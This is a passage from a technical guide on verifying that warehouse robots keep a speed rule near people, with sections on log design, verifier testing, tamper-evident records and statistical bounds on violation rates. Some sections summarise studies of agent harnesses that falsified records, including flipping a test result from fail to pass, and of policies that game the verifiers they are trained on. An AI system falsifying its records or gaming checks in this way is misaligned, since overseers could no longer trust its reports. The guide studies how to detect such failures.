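| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record number, robot, requirement | Reveals missing or duplicate records |
| Versions | Policy, safety controller, sensor software, verifier, and the exact formula with its thresholds | Shows which system the verdict applies to |
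| Times | Start, half-second mark and end, with the clock used and its estimated error | Lets others recalculate when R1 applied |
| Verdict | Satisfied, violated or inconclusive, with the rule that produced it | Provides the counts |
| Margin | Smallest speed margin, when it occurred, and how long any violation lasted | Separates slight from serious violations |
| Readings | Every distance and speed reading from at least 0.5 s before the half-second mark, each with its time and source | Lets others repeat the check |
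| Gaps | Start, length and sensor for each missing stretch | Explains inconclusive verdicts |
| Place and conditions | Position in the warehouse, load, floor condition if known | Shows whether violations cluster, for example in the loading bay |
| Task | Current command, its identifier and whether it was active or cancelled | Helps to find the cause |
| Interventions | Speed the policy requested, speed the safety controller allowed, any stop | Separates the policy's behaviour from the controller's |

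Besides recording encounters, the verifier should write a short record at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, even when nobody is near. Otherwise an hour in which the robots met no one looks the same in the log as an hour in which the verifier was switched off.

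## Testing the verifier and securing its log

The verdicts in the log are only as reliable as the program and sensors that produce them, so the developer needs separate evidence that the verifier works. The verifier can fail in four ways, and a test for one usually misses the others.

| Fault | Example in the warehouse | Effect on the log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The verifier uses the bounded-response version of R1 | "Satisfied" for a robot that slows down only for an instant every half-second | Short made-up runs with known answers |
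| Wrong code | The program drops the oldest reading from its half-second window | Occasional wrong verdicts near the half-second mark | A separate program run on the same readings |
| Wrong inputs | Distance readings are 0.2 m too high | Some encounters start late or not at all | Independent measurements of speed and distance |
| No trigger | The sensors never detect a kneeling person | No entry | An independent record of where people were |

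Programmers can easily overlook a wrong formula, because code that implements it correctly passes every test derived from it. Someone who knows the warehouse but didn't write the formula should therefore describe a few dozen short runs and decide the right verdict for each.

Errors in the verifier's code are easier to find. A monitor generated by a tool such as RTAMT can recheck the stored readings, and any difference between its verdicts and the verifier's points to a bug in one of the programs.

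Input errors can do more damage than their size suggests. If measured distances are 0.2 m too high, R1 still protects a person at 1.0 m. But a person at 1.4 m appears to be at 1.6 m, so the verifier starts no encounter. The error has shrunk the zone it checks from 1.5 m to 1.3 m.

The verifier can check some of its inputs as it runs. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues wrote monitors for a search-and-rescue drone. The drone's plan assumes that each picture covers the whole area below, but a picture may miss part of that area if the drone tilts. The user would then wrongly believe that the drone had searched everywhere, which Gorostiaga and colleagues call a "silent mission failure". Their monitor checks that the drone stays level to within about 3° while the camera takes each picture. A warehouse verifier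 could similarly check that a post at a known position appears at the right distance.

Staged violations work well for finding the first three faults in the table, but they often miss the fourth because people tend to stage them with an upright dummy in good light. The developer should stage some with the dummy kneeling or half hidden behind a pallet, and count how often the log contains any entry.

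### When the verifier shares the robot's perception

Suppose the policy and the verifier get their distances from the same person detector, and the detector misses a worker kneeling beside a shelf. The robot drives past at 1.0 m/s and breaks R1, but the log has no entry for the violation because the verifier missed the worker too.

The recorded violation rate may even fall as the detector misses more people, because the log contains only encounters in which the robot detected the person and had a chance to slow down.

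Giving the verifier its own sensor helps, but two sensors of the same type often have the same weaknesses. A second lidar would still work if dirt covered the first, but both could miss a person behind a translucent curtain. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is better. For instance, a radio sensor that detects tags worn by the staff would work through the curtain, though it would miss a visitor without a tag.

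### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) examine how much reliability a simple, truly separate second channel adds when either channel can bring about a safe state. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The requirement was instead that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so a claim that its design contains no faults is at least plausible.

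Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels underestimates how often both fail. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, and each channel fails in 10% of those and in no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 encounters, so multiplying the rates gives a joint failure once in a million. But even if the channels fail independently within the difficult encounters, both fail in 1% of them. That is once in 10,000 encounters overall, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying.

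Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different kind of probability for the simple channel. *p<sub>A</sub>* is the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, while *p<sub>B</sub>* is the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand *and* B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

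$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The result depends on several conditions:

- Perfection means that channel B never has a critical failure, however long it operates. A proof that B matches its specification is evidence for this but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.
- The channels share as little machinery as possible.
- The formula covers design faults. Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.
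- If a test or an analysis finds a fault in B, the claim of perfection is gone, and the developer has to replace the channel.

Nobody knows *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If channel A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes, including shared sensors, into a separate term *C*:

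$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B$$

Here *P<sub>A</sub>* and *P<sub>B</sub>* are the assessor's own estimates, and *C* is the assessor's probability that a common fault exists. The formula assumes that such a fault would make the system certain to fail. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of *C* for two channels that share almost nothing. They think random testing under realistic conditions can support values of *P<sub>A</sub>* down to about 1 in 10,000. *P<sub>B</sub>* is harder to estimate. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and proposes how much weight an assessor should give each.

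In the warehouse, channel A could be the learned policy and channel B the conventional safety controller. Suppose that, with correct distances, the policy alone would break R1 in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the assessor estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the controller has a design fault. The product is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the developer's claim. But suppose both also rely on a detector that misses the person in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the robot drives too fast each time. These misses add to the total in the same way as *C*, bringing it to about 1 in 990, which is ten times worse than the claim, and improving the controller would barely reduce it.

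A verifier that only records violations can't prevent them, but the same reasoning gives a limit on unrecorded ones. A violation can go unrecorded only if the robot breaks R1 and the verifier is imperfect. The formula and code may be simple enough to claim that they are perfect, but the person detector is not, so its misses should be included in *C*.

### How researchers validate robot verifiers

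*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies. It uses "verifier" to mean anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including human judges and the reward models used in training. It concludes that cheaper, faster verifiers are less credible. That conclusion comes from comparing published methods, not from running them all on the same test, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

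A specification-based verifier, such as the one for R1, applies a rule written in advance. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, and some of these verifiers come with proofs. But the result holds only if the rule, the measurements and any model of the robot's motion are correct. Tests in a simulator don't expose measurement errors, because the simulator supplies the exact position of every object. SafeManip, for example, checks temporal-logic safety rules against the simulator's own data and leaves the perception needed on a real robot for future work.

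A proof may also not cover the system that is actually run. Wan and colleagues describe a safety filter with a theorem that holds for an exact mathematical function, but their experiments used a neural network that approximates the function, without the extra check needed to extend the guarantee to the network.

When an AI model writes the rule, a wrong formula is more likely to go unnoticed. In the Code-as-Monitor system, for example, a model generates the checking code from images and text. The system tests that the code runs, but not that it checks what the task requires.

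A learned verifier uses a neural network to judge behaviour, often from video. It can judge things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, but its accuracy depends on its training data. In one benchmark, leading multimodal models used as judges made mistakes that people would not, such as marking a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The verifiers that need the least computation read signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty about the next action. They share all the policy's blind spots, because a failure that resembles the policy's training data can still get a good score.

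To validate a specification-based verifier, the developer has to check the rule against its purpose and the measurements against better instruments. For learned verifiers, Wan and colleagues found three methods in the literature:

- Compare the verifier's judgements with human labels on a fixed set of recordings.
- Train a policy with the verifier and see whether the policy really improves.
- Search for behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts.

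Reports of the first method often give a single agreement rate. This rate doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures, and readers can't tell how precise it is without the number of recordings. It also applies only to the kind of recording tested. In one study, a verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on AI-generated videos than on real ones.

The verifier for R1 applies a written rule to distances from a learned detector, so its validation has to include the detector's error rate in this warehouse, with misses and false detections counted separately. Enough false detections would lower the violation rate without making anyone safer. If the detector mistakes a post for a person, the robot slows down and the log records a "satisfied" encounter that never took place.

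The search for wrongly accepted behaviour matters most if the developer uses the verdicts to train the next policy. Training would reward any behaviour that gets a good verdict, including driving where the sensors tend to lose track of people. Wan and colleagues suggest using a panel of verifiers that played no part in the training to score the policy before and after it. If the training verifier's score rises by 8 points and the panel's by 2, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. They found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit learned robot verifiers.

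Retraining the policy can also invalidate a verifier's statistical guarantee. Some verifiers attach an error margin calibrated to cover, say, 95% of later cases. The guarantee requires those cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which may no longer be true once the policy behaves differently.

### Protecting the record

Even a correct verdict is useless as evidence if somebody can quietly change it later. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing any part of the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

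$$h_i = \text{hash}(\text{record}_i,\ i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes record 500 from "violated" to "satisfied", its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the link to record 501, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, or delete the last hundred records and leave a shorter, valid chain.

A digital signature makes recalculation harder because it requires a secret key, but it doesn't protect against whoever holds that key. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that signs and timestamps the records of software agents, and acknowledges that a key holder could sign a false record that no later check would detect.

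An outside checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash, kept by someone other than the developer, such as the customer or a public timestamping service. If the developer later replaces or shortens the log, it won't match the checkpoint. Records written since the last checkpoint are not protected. With all twenty robots running, the fleet has about 600 encounters an hour, so a daily checkpoint could leave the records of more than 14,000 encounters unprotected.

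Replay means running the verifier again on the stored readings and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. It can expose a verdict that doesn't follow from the readings, and it lets the developer correct earlier verdicts after finding a wrong formula. If the readings are wrong, replay repeats the mistake. Replaying a verifier is much easier than replaying a software agent, whose tools may give different answers the second time. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, only 2 of 10 replays that used tools finished, because the system couldn't substitute stored answers for the tools.

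| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Changed, missing or reordered records within the chain | A recalculated chain, or one cut short at the end |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | False records signed by the key holder |
| Outside checkpoint | A log replaced or shortened after the checkpoint | Changes made before the checkpoint |
| Replay | Verdicts that don't follow from the stored readings | Wrong or missing readings |
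| Independent record | Events missing from the log, and invented ones | Events missing from both records |

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) tests a hash chain and replay on robot data. The prototype records changes in how a robot's software represents its surroundings, such as a cup now being inside a cupboard. Replay reproduced the exact final state for all 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The checks detected all 412 corruptions that Li introduced, and the protection increased storage by less than 2%.

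However, the prototype is too slow for the warehouse. It rechecks the whole chain before adding each record, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of records. Writing 500 records took 52 seconds, so writing 120,000 would take about five weeks. Li says a faster writer is necessary for real use. The prototype also allows only one writer, so each robot would need its own chain.

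### Integrity and completeness

Apart from the independent record, all these methods protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. The claim that the log contains every encounter (G6) is about completeness. An unaltered log can still be incomplete, because a signature cannot reveal an event that the verifier never recorded.

NovaFabric's checks rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. But its records contained on average only about 65% of the evidence that each test scenario should have produced, because the system doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

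*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general point by comparing two possible worlds. In one, a software agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, and their signatures are equally valid. Any rule based only on the log must give the same answer in both worlds, so an auditor using such a rule can never safely conclude that every email had permission. To rule out the third email, the auditor needs a record from another source, such as the mail server.

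Zhao also points out that a single proven exception refutes a claim about *every* email, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence that no email is missing. The claim about R1 allows a certain rate of violations, so the developer only has to show that the log didn't miss enough of them to push the rate over the limit.

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on software agents that write code, not robots. A program called a harness runs such an agent, passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and records what happened. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and then made it write 28 false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

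A program outside the harness kept its own ledger of messages, processes started and files changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record in both directions exposed all 28 falsehoods. This was the easiest test, because Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

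Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent left out tool calls that the model had made, yet the records looked orderly. Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, a majority of human readers noticed only 37% of the alterations. One AI reader noticed 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

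In another of their tests, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before either the model or the record received it. The ledger of messages therefore contained the same false result. This resembles the problem of shared perception, where two programs that share a detector can both miss the same person. Only the ledger of processes exposed the change, because it had stored the test program's exit code. It did so in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide.

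These detection rates don't carry over to a warehouse. A program placed between a harness and its model can log every message, but there is no comparable way to log every person in an aisle. The second record has to come from another sensor, which makes its own mistakes.

### The camera audit

For the warehouse, the developer uses ceiling cameras. A pallet that hides a kneeling person from a robot usually doesn't hide that person from a camera overhead. The customer stores the footage, so the developer can't edit it.

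The audit covers 2,000 encounters. At 30 encounters per operating hour, that takes about 67 operating hours, or 200 minutes with all twenty robots running. A single afternoon would be long enough but might not be typical, so the developer spreads the audit over the whole period of the log:

1. Choose 200 separate minutes at random, across all shifts, before looking at the log for those minutes.
2. Have reviewers mark every encounter that begins in those minutes, using distances measured from the footage and without access to the log.
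3. Set borderline cases aside and list them separately. If the cameras can be wrong by 0.1 m, a person who appears to be 1.45 m away may really have been outside the zone.
4. Match the remaining encounters with the log by robot, time and place, in both directions.

The reviewers find 2,000 clear encounters, and the log has entries for all but 10 of them. For simplicity, suppose that every log entry from those minutes matches a real encounter. The audit can't reveal encounters that both the cameras and the robots missed, so the developer should also report any areas the cameras don't cover.

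If the verifier's minute-by-minute status records are also missing for an omitted case, the verifier was probably off. A gap in the record numbers suggests that the log lost an entry after the verifier created it. If neither has gaps, the sensors probably missed the person, which is the most worrying explanation because the robot would have had no reason to slow down. The developer should measure the robot's speed in all ten cases from the footage and not assume that violations are as rare in them as in the logged cases.

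Ten missing encounters in 2,000 is 1 in 200, while the claim allows a violation in only 1 in 10,000. Omissions at this rate could easily hide enough violations to make the claim false, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be higher or lower. If the sensors caused the omissions, the verifier as a whole can't count as "possibly perfect" either, even if its formula and code have no faults.

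The audit showed that G6 is false. The developer has to replace it with a claim that the log omits at most a stated share of encounters. The developer then has to add up the 3 recorded violations, any in the 597 inconclusive encounters, and any that could be in the omitted encounters.

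## What can be claimed from counts of verdicts

Three recorded violations in 119,403 decided encounters (those with a verdict of satisfied or violated) give a rate of 0.0025%. But if the true rate were twice as high, the fleet would still produce three or fewer violations in about 15% of periods of this length. The safety case therefore needs an upper bound on the true rate at a stated confidence level, and the bound has to allow for encounters that were inconclusive or missing from the log.

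### Choosing what to count

The developer could express the rate per hour, per kilometre or per encounter. A rate per hour depends on how busy the warehouse is. If the number of staff doubles, violations per hour may double even though the robots behave as before. Kilometres suit cars better than robots that spend much of the day waiting. Encounters are the best unit for R1 because each is one opportunity to break it. The report should also give the number of encounters per hour, since a policy that drives past people more often can cause more violations at the same rate per encounter.

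Counting trials in smaller units can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose an encounter lasts three seconds and the verifier reads the speed ten times a second. Counting each reading as a separate trial would turn 120,000 encounters into 3.6 million trials, but the readings aren't independent, because a robot that is slow in one will almost certainly be slow in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, not each camera or lidar sample behind it.

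The developer should write down the rules before looking at the data: the period, the software version, the confidence level, the treatment of inconclusive verdicts, and when one encounter ends and the next begins. Otherwise the developer can easily restart the count after a bad week. A fleet that is slightly too dangerous to accept has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developer can run the test ten times and report the best result, the chance is about 40%.

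### A log with no violations

Suppose the log contained no violations at all. If each encounter independently has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of *n* encounters without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) gives this derivation of the rule of three. To support a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000", the developer needs 3/*n* to be 0.0001 or less, which takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation.

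The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 clean encounters would happen at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the fleet meets the limit, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

Assuming that the next encounter will be a violation gives a rate of 1 in 30,001, which Scholz calculates is an upper bound with only 63% confidence.

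### The bounds for the warehouse

With some violations in the log, the same reasoning needs the probability of seeing that many or fewer. When encounters are numerous and violations rare, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the expected count *μ*. For *k* recorded violations, the upper bound on *μ* is the value that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

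Statistical software can solve this directly. The solution is half the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(*k* + 1) degrees of freedom, which is the upper end of an interval that Zielinski (2021) attributes to Garwood's work of 1936. Dividing *μ* by the number of encounters gives the bound on the rate. It also shows how many encounters the developer would need for the claim of 1 in 10,000:

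| Violations in the log | Upper bound on the expected count | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 |
| 6 | 11.84 | 118,400 |

For the decided encounters, the bound is 7.75 divided by 119,403, or about 0.0065%. This is below the 0.01% limit, so the claim would hold if these were the only encounters.

Leaving out the 597 inconclusive encounters is fair only if violations are no more common in them than in the rest, which is doubtful. If the developer counts them all as violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.53%.

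The camera audit found that 10 of 2,000 encounters, or 0.5%, were missing from the log. The upper bound for 10 events is 16.96, so the true share could be as high as about 0.85%.

| Count | Events | Encounters | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among decided encounters | 3 | 119,403 | 0.0025% | 0.0065% |
| Violations plus inconclusive verdicts | 600 | 120,000 | 0.50% | 0.53% |
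| Encounters missing from the log | 10 | 2,000 | 0.50% | 0.85% |

If every missing encounter was also a violation, the bounds for the last two rows add up to about 1.4%, nearly 140 times the limit. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the developer can be only 90% confident in the sum.

The log alone therefore does not support the claim. The table of Poisson bounds shows that, with about 120,000 encounters, the bound stays within the limit only if there are at most 6 violations. The log already has 3, so the claim also needs evidence that no more than 3 violations occurred among the 597 inconclusive encounters and the roughly 600 missing ones.

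G7's allowance of up to 9 hidden violations among the inconclusive encounters is therefore also too high. With 12 violations in total, the rate during the 4,000 hours would be at the limit, but the upper bound on the fleet's underlying rate would be 0.016%. The developer should lower the figure in G7 to 3, or lower if some of the missing encounters may have been violations.

A rate of 3 in 1,200 is still about a hundred times the rate in the decided encounters, so the claim may well be true. To establish it, the developer could first check the 597 inconclusive encounters against the camera footage. This would be tedious but feasible, because the log gives the time and place of each encounter.

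The missing encounters are much harder to deal with. If the robots kept to R1 in all ten cases the audit found, there would be no omitted violations in the 2,000 encounters audited, and the rule of three would give a bound of 0.15%, fifteen times the limit. If the footage cleared all 597 inconclusive encounters, the recorded violations would use up about 0.0065 of the 0.01 percentage points allowed, leaving 0.0035 for omitted violations. To bring the bound down to 0.0035%, the developer would have to audit about 85,000 encounters, most of the log. It would probably be better to find out why the sensors miss people, fix the problem and collect a new log.

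Medicine has the same problem with unreported events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" first ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, then how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares two surveys that both found no burglaries. This result is fairly good evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of the population responded, but not if only 10% did. The warehouse log covers about 99.5% of encounters, which would be excellent for a burglary survey but is too low to support a limit of 0.01%.

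### Clustered encounters

The calculations so far assume that encounters are independent. But one robot's encounters during a shift share a floor, a load and perhaps a dirty sensor, so if one ends in a violation, the others are more likely to as well.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation *ρ* between two encounters in the same group. For groups of *m* encounters, clustering multiplies the variance of the total count by a factor called the design effect:

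$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the sample size by this factor gives the approximate number of independent encounters that would provide the same information. With 100 encounters per robot-shift and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, so the 119,403 decided encounters are equivalent to about 60,000 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 between encounters in the same shift is large for such rare events. If the violation rate is 1 in 10,000, then after one violation, the chance of a violation in any other encounter of that shift is about 1 in 100. In a shift of about 100 encounters, a violation is therefore accompanied by about one more on average.

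The effect on the bound depends on how the developer treats the three violations. If the developer halves both the violations and the encounters, the observed rate stays the same and the upper bound is about 0.0092%, barely within the limit. A more cautious assessor would halve only the encounters, which gives an upper bound of 0.013%. For a log without violations, this much clustering would raise the required number of encounters from 30,000 to about 60,000.

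The developer can't estimate the correlation from three violations. Near misses, such as speeds within 0.02 m/s of the limit, are more common and might give a rough estimate, although they may cluster differently from violations. Grouping by shift also doesn't account for faults that all twenty robots share, such as a mistake in the policy that appears only when the warehouse is decorated for Christmas. A log from June would not show that mistake, however many encounters it included.

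### Conservative Bayesian inference

The bounds above don't include anything the developer knew before switching the fleet on, such as a proof that the safety controller works. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a "prior", a probability distribution over the possible violation rates, and updates it using the log. The updated distribution gives the probability that the fleet meets the limit.

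Choosing the prior is difficult. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure, but hardly anyone can justify a complete curve. When the data contain few or no violations, the shape of the curve strongly affects the answer, so choosing one for mathematical convenience can make the result far too optimistic.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply a method that avoids this, called conservative Bayesian inference, to self-driving cars. For the warehouse, it works as follows:

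1. **State only what the evidence justifies.** Suppose the developer is 90% confident, before the fleet starts, that the violation rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement.
2. **Choose the question.** Here it is how probable it is, given the log, that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
3. **Find the least favourable prior.** For a log without violations, it has only two possible rates. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that fits the developer's statement, and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the log has the most trouble ruling it out.
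4. **Update that prior with the log.** Every other prior that fits the statement would give at least as much confidence.

Let *θ* be the prior confidence, *ε* the rate it refers to, and *p* the limit in the claim. After *n* encounters without a violation, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The top line is the probability that the fleet is good and has a clean log. The second term below it is the probability that the fleet is just over the limit and has a clean log anyway. With *ε* at 1 in 100,000, this many clean encounters are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000:

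| Prior confidence | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles would be enough with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, but that the figure rose to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

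The prior is the only reason less data is needed. Someone who starts out 90% confident needs the data only to halve the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this initial confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems with similar verification were free of faults. In the warehouse, the best source would be the conventional safety controller. If the 90% reflects only the development team's enthusiasm, the resulting 95% will look precise without being well founded.

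The method also can't support a stricter claim than the prior statement. If the developer has said nothing about rates below 1 in 100,000, a log of any length gives no confidence in a claim of 1 in a million.

### What three violations do to the result

Even a few violations can change the result drastically. If the good fleets in the prior might be nearly perfect, a sceptic can argue that a nearly perfect fleet would hardly ever produce three violations, so this one is probably not among them. The answer then depends on the lowest violation rate that the developer considers possible. For 3 violations in 119,403 encounters and the same 90% prior confidence, the formula in Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives:

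| Lowest rate considered possible | Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 55% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |

Taking the least favourable prior has the odd consequence that allowing for a better fleet makes the conclusion worse. Zhao and colleagues report the same effect for cars. In an example with 43 fatalities, their method needed about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical calculation could support with 5 billion. They consider the extra miles necessary to avoid hidden optimism.

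For the warehouse, the Poisson bound is probably more useful, because nobody has a good argument for the lowest possible violation rate. The developer should choose the method in advance, along with the other rules. Otherwise the developer could pick the Bayesian method after a clean log and the Poisson bound after a log with violations.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst case for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. For example, the warehouse manager may want to know the chance of no violations next month, rather than a bound on the rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst case for questions of this kind.

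### Reusing a log after a change

If a warehouse rearranges its aisles after the developer has collected a good log, the developer can still use that log through conservative Bayesian inference. To do so, they state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. This keeps the evidence in the log without assuming that the rearrangement made no difference.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in city A, just enough for the claim to hold there, and is about to move to city B. The number of fatality-free miles it then needs in city B depends heavily on the confidence that B is no more dangerous:

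| Confidence that city B is no worse | Further miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80%, the car needs more miles in city B than it needed in city A, because the strong prior confidence applied only to A. Evidence from city A can even be counterproductive. After an enormous number of clean miles there, the least favourable explanation is that A is exceptionally easy, so the record provides little evidence about B. The same mathematics applies to a new software version in the same city.

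*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a variant in which the assessor also has some direct confidence in the new conditions. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter goes on to drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the paper uses this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% prior confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

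The reported confidence is 0.844 with 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, which is estimated to be the same increase that about 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Without winter data, a prior that puts 80% at 1 in 10,000 and 20% just above 1 in 1,000 is compatible with all the stated assumptions. After 200 clean summer scenarios, it gives

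$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.980}{0.8 \times 0.980 + 0.2 \times 0.819} \approx 0.827$$

This is lower than 0.844, which is supposed to be the worst case. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so readers can't easily find the source of the difference. The example is also purely numerical and covers only a change of environment, leaving software updates for future work. Its main lesson for the warehouse is probably still sound: an old log can reduce the new evidence needed, but by much less than the log's size suggests.

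### When the log doesn't say what went wrong

Salako and Muhammad's paper, also from August 2026, examines logs that record failures but not their type. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails in at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions.

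Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but the effect can then be very large. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the original claim. An assessor who ignores the type would require only about a thousandth as many. That figure is too optimistic, even though both assessors used the least favourable prior, because the second assessor chose it for a cruder model of failure.

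The reason is similar to the one for the three violations. A sceptic may suppose that a good monitor almost never makes a particular type of mistake, so a single mistake of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor *never* makes it, no amount of later success restores confidence. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two of one type, two of the other, or one of each.

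In the warehouse, a violation could happen because the robot detected a person too late or braked too weakly. The readings stored with each verdict usually show which. Salako and Muhammad's targets are illustrative, so the factor of a thousand will not apply to a fleet with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad also assume that somebody has classified every failure correctly.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extended the conservative method to tests that may be correlated. In Salako and Muhammad's later version, an assessor with any doubt about independence gains confidence as the run of successes grows, but eventually loses it again. A very long clean run may mean that conditions were easy throughout, and a bad monitor would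 also pass under easy conditions. This is another reason to store the conditions with each verdict.

### Violations and injuries

Even a perfect bound on the violation rate would not be a bound on the rate of injuries. The two are connected by

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(V)\,P(\text{injury} \mid V) + P(\text{not } V)\,P(\text{injury} \mid \text{not } V)$$

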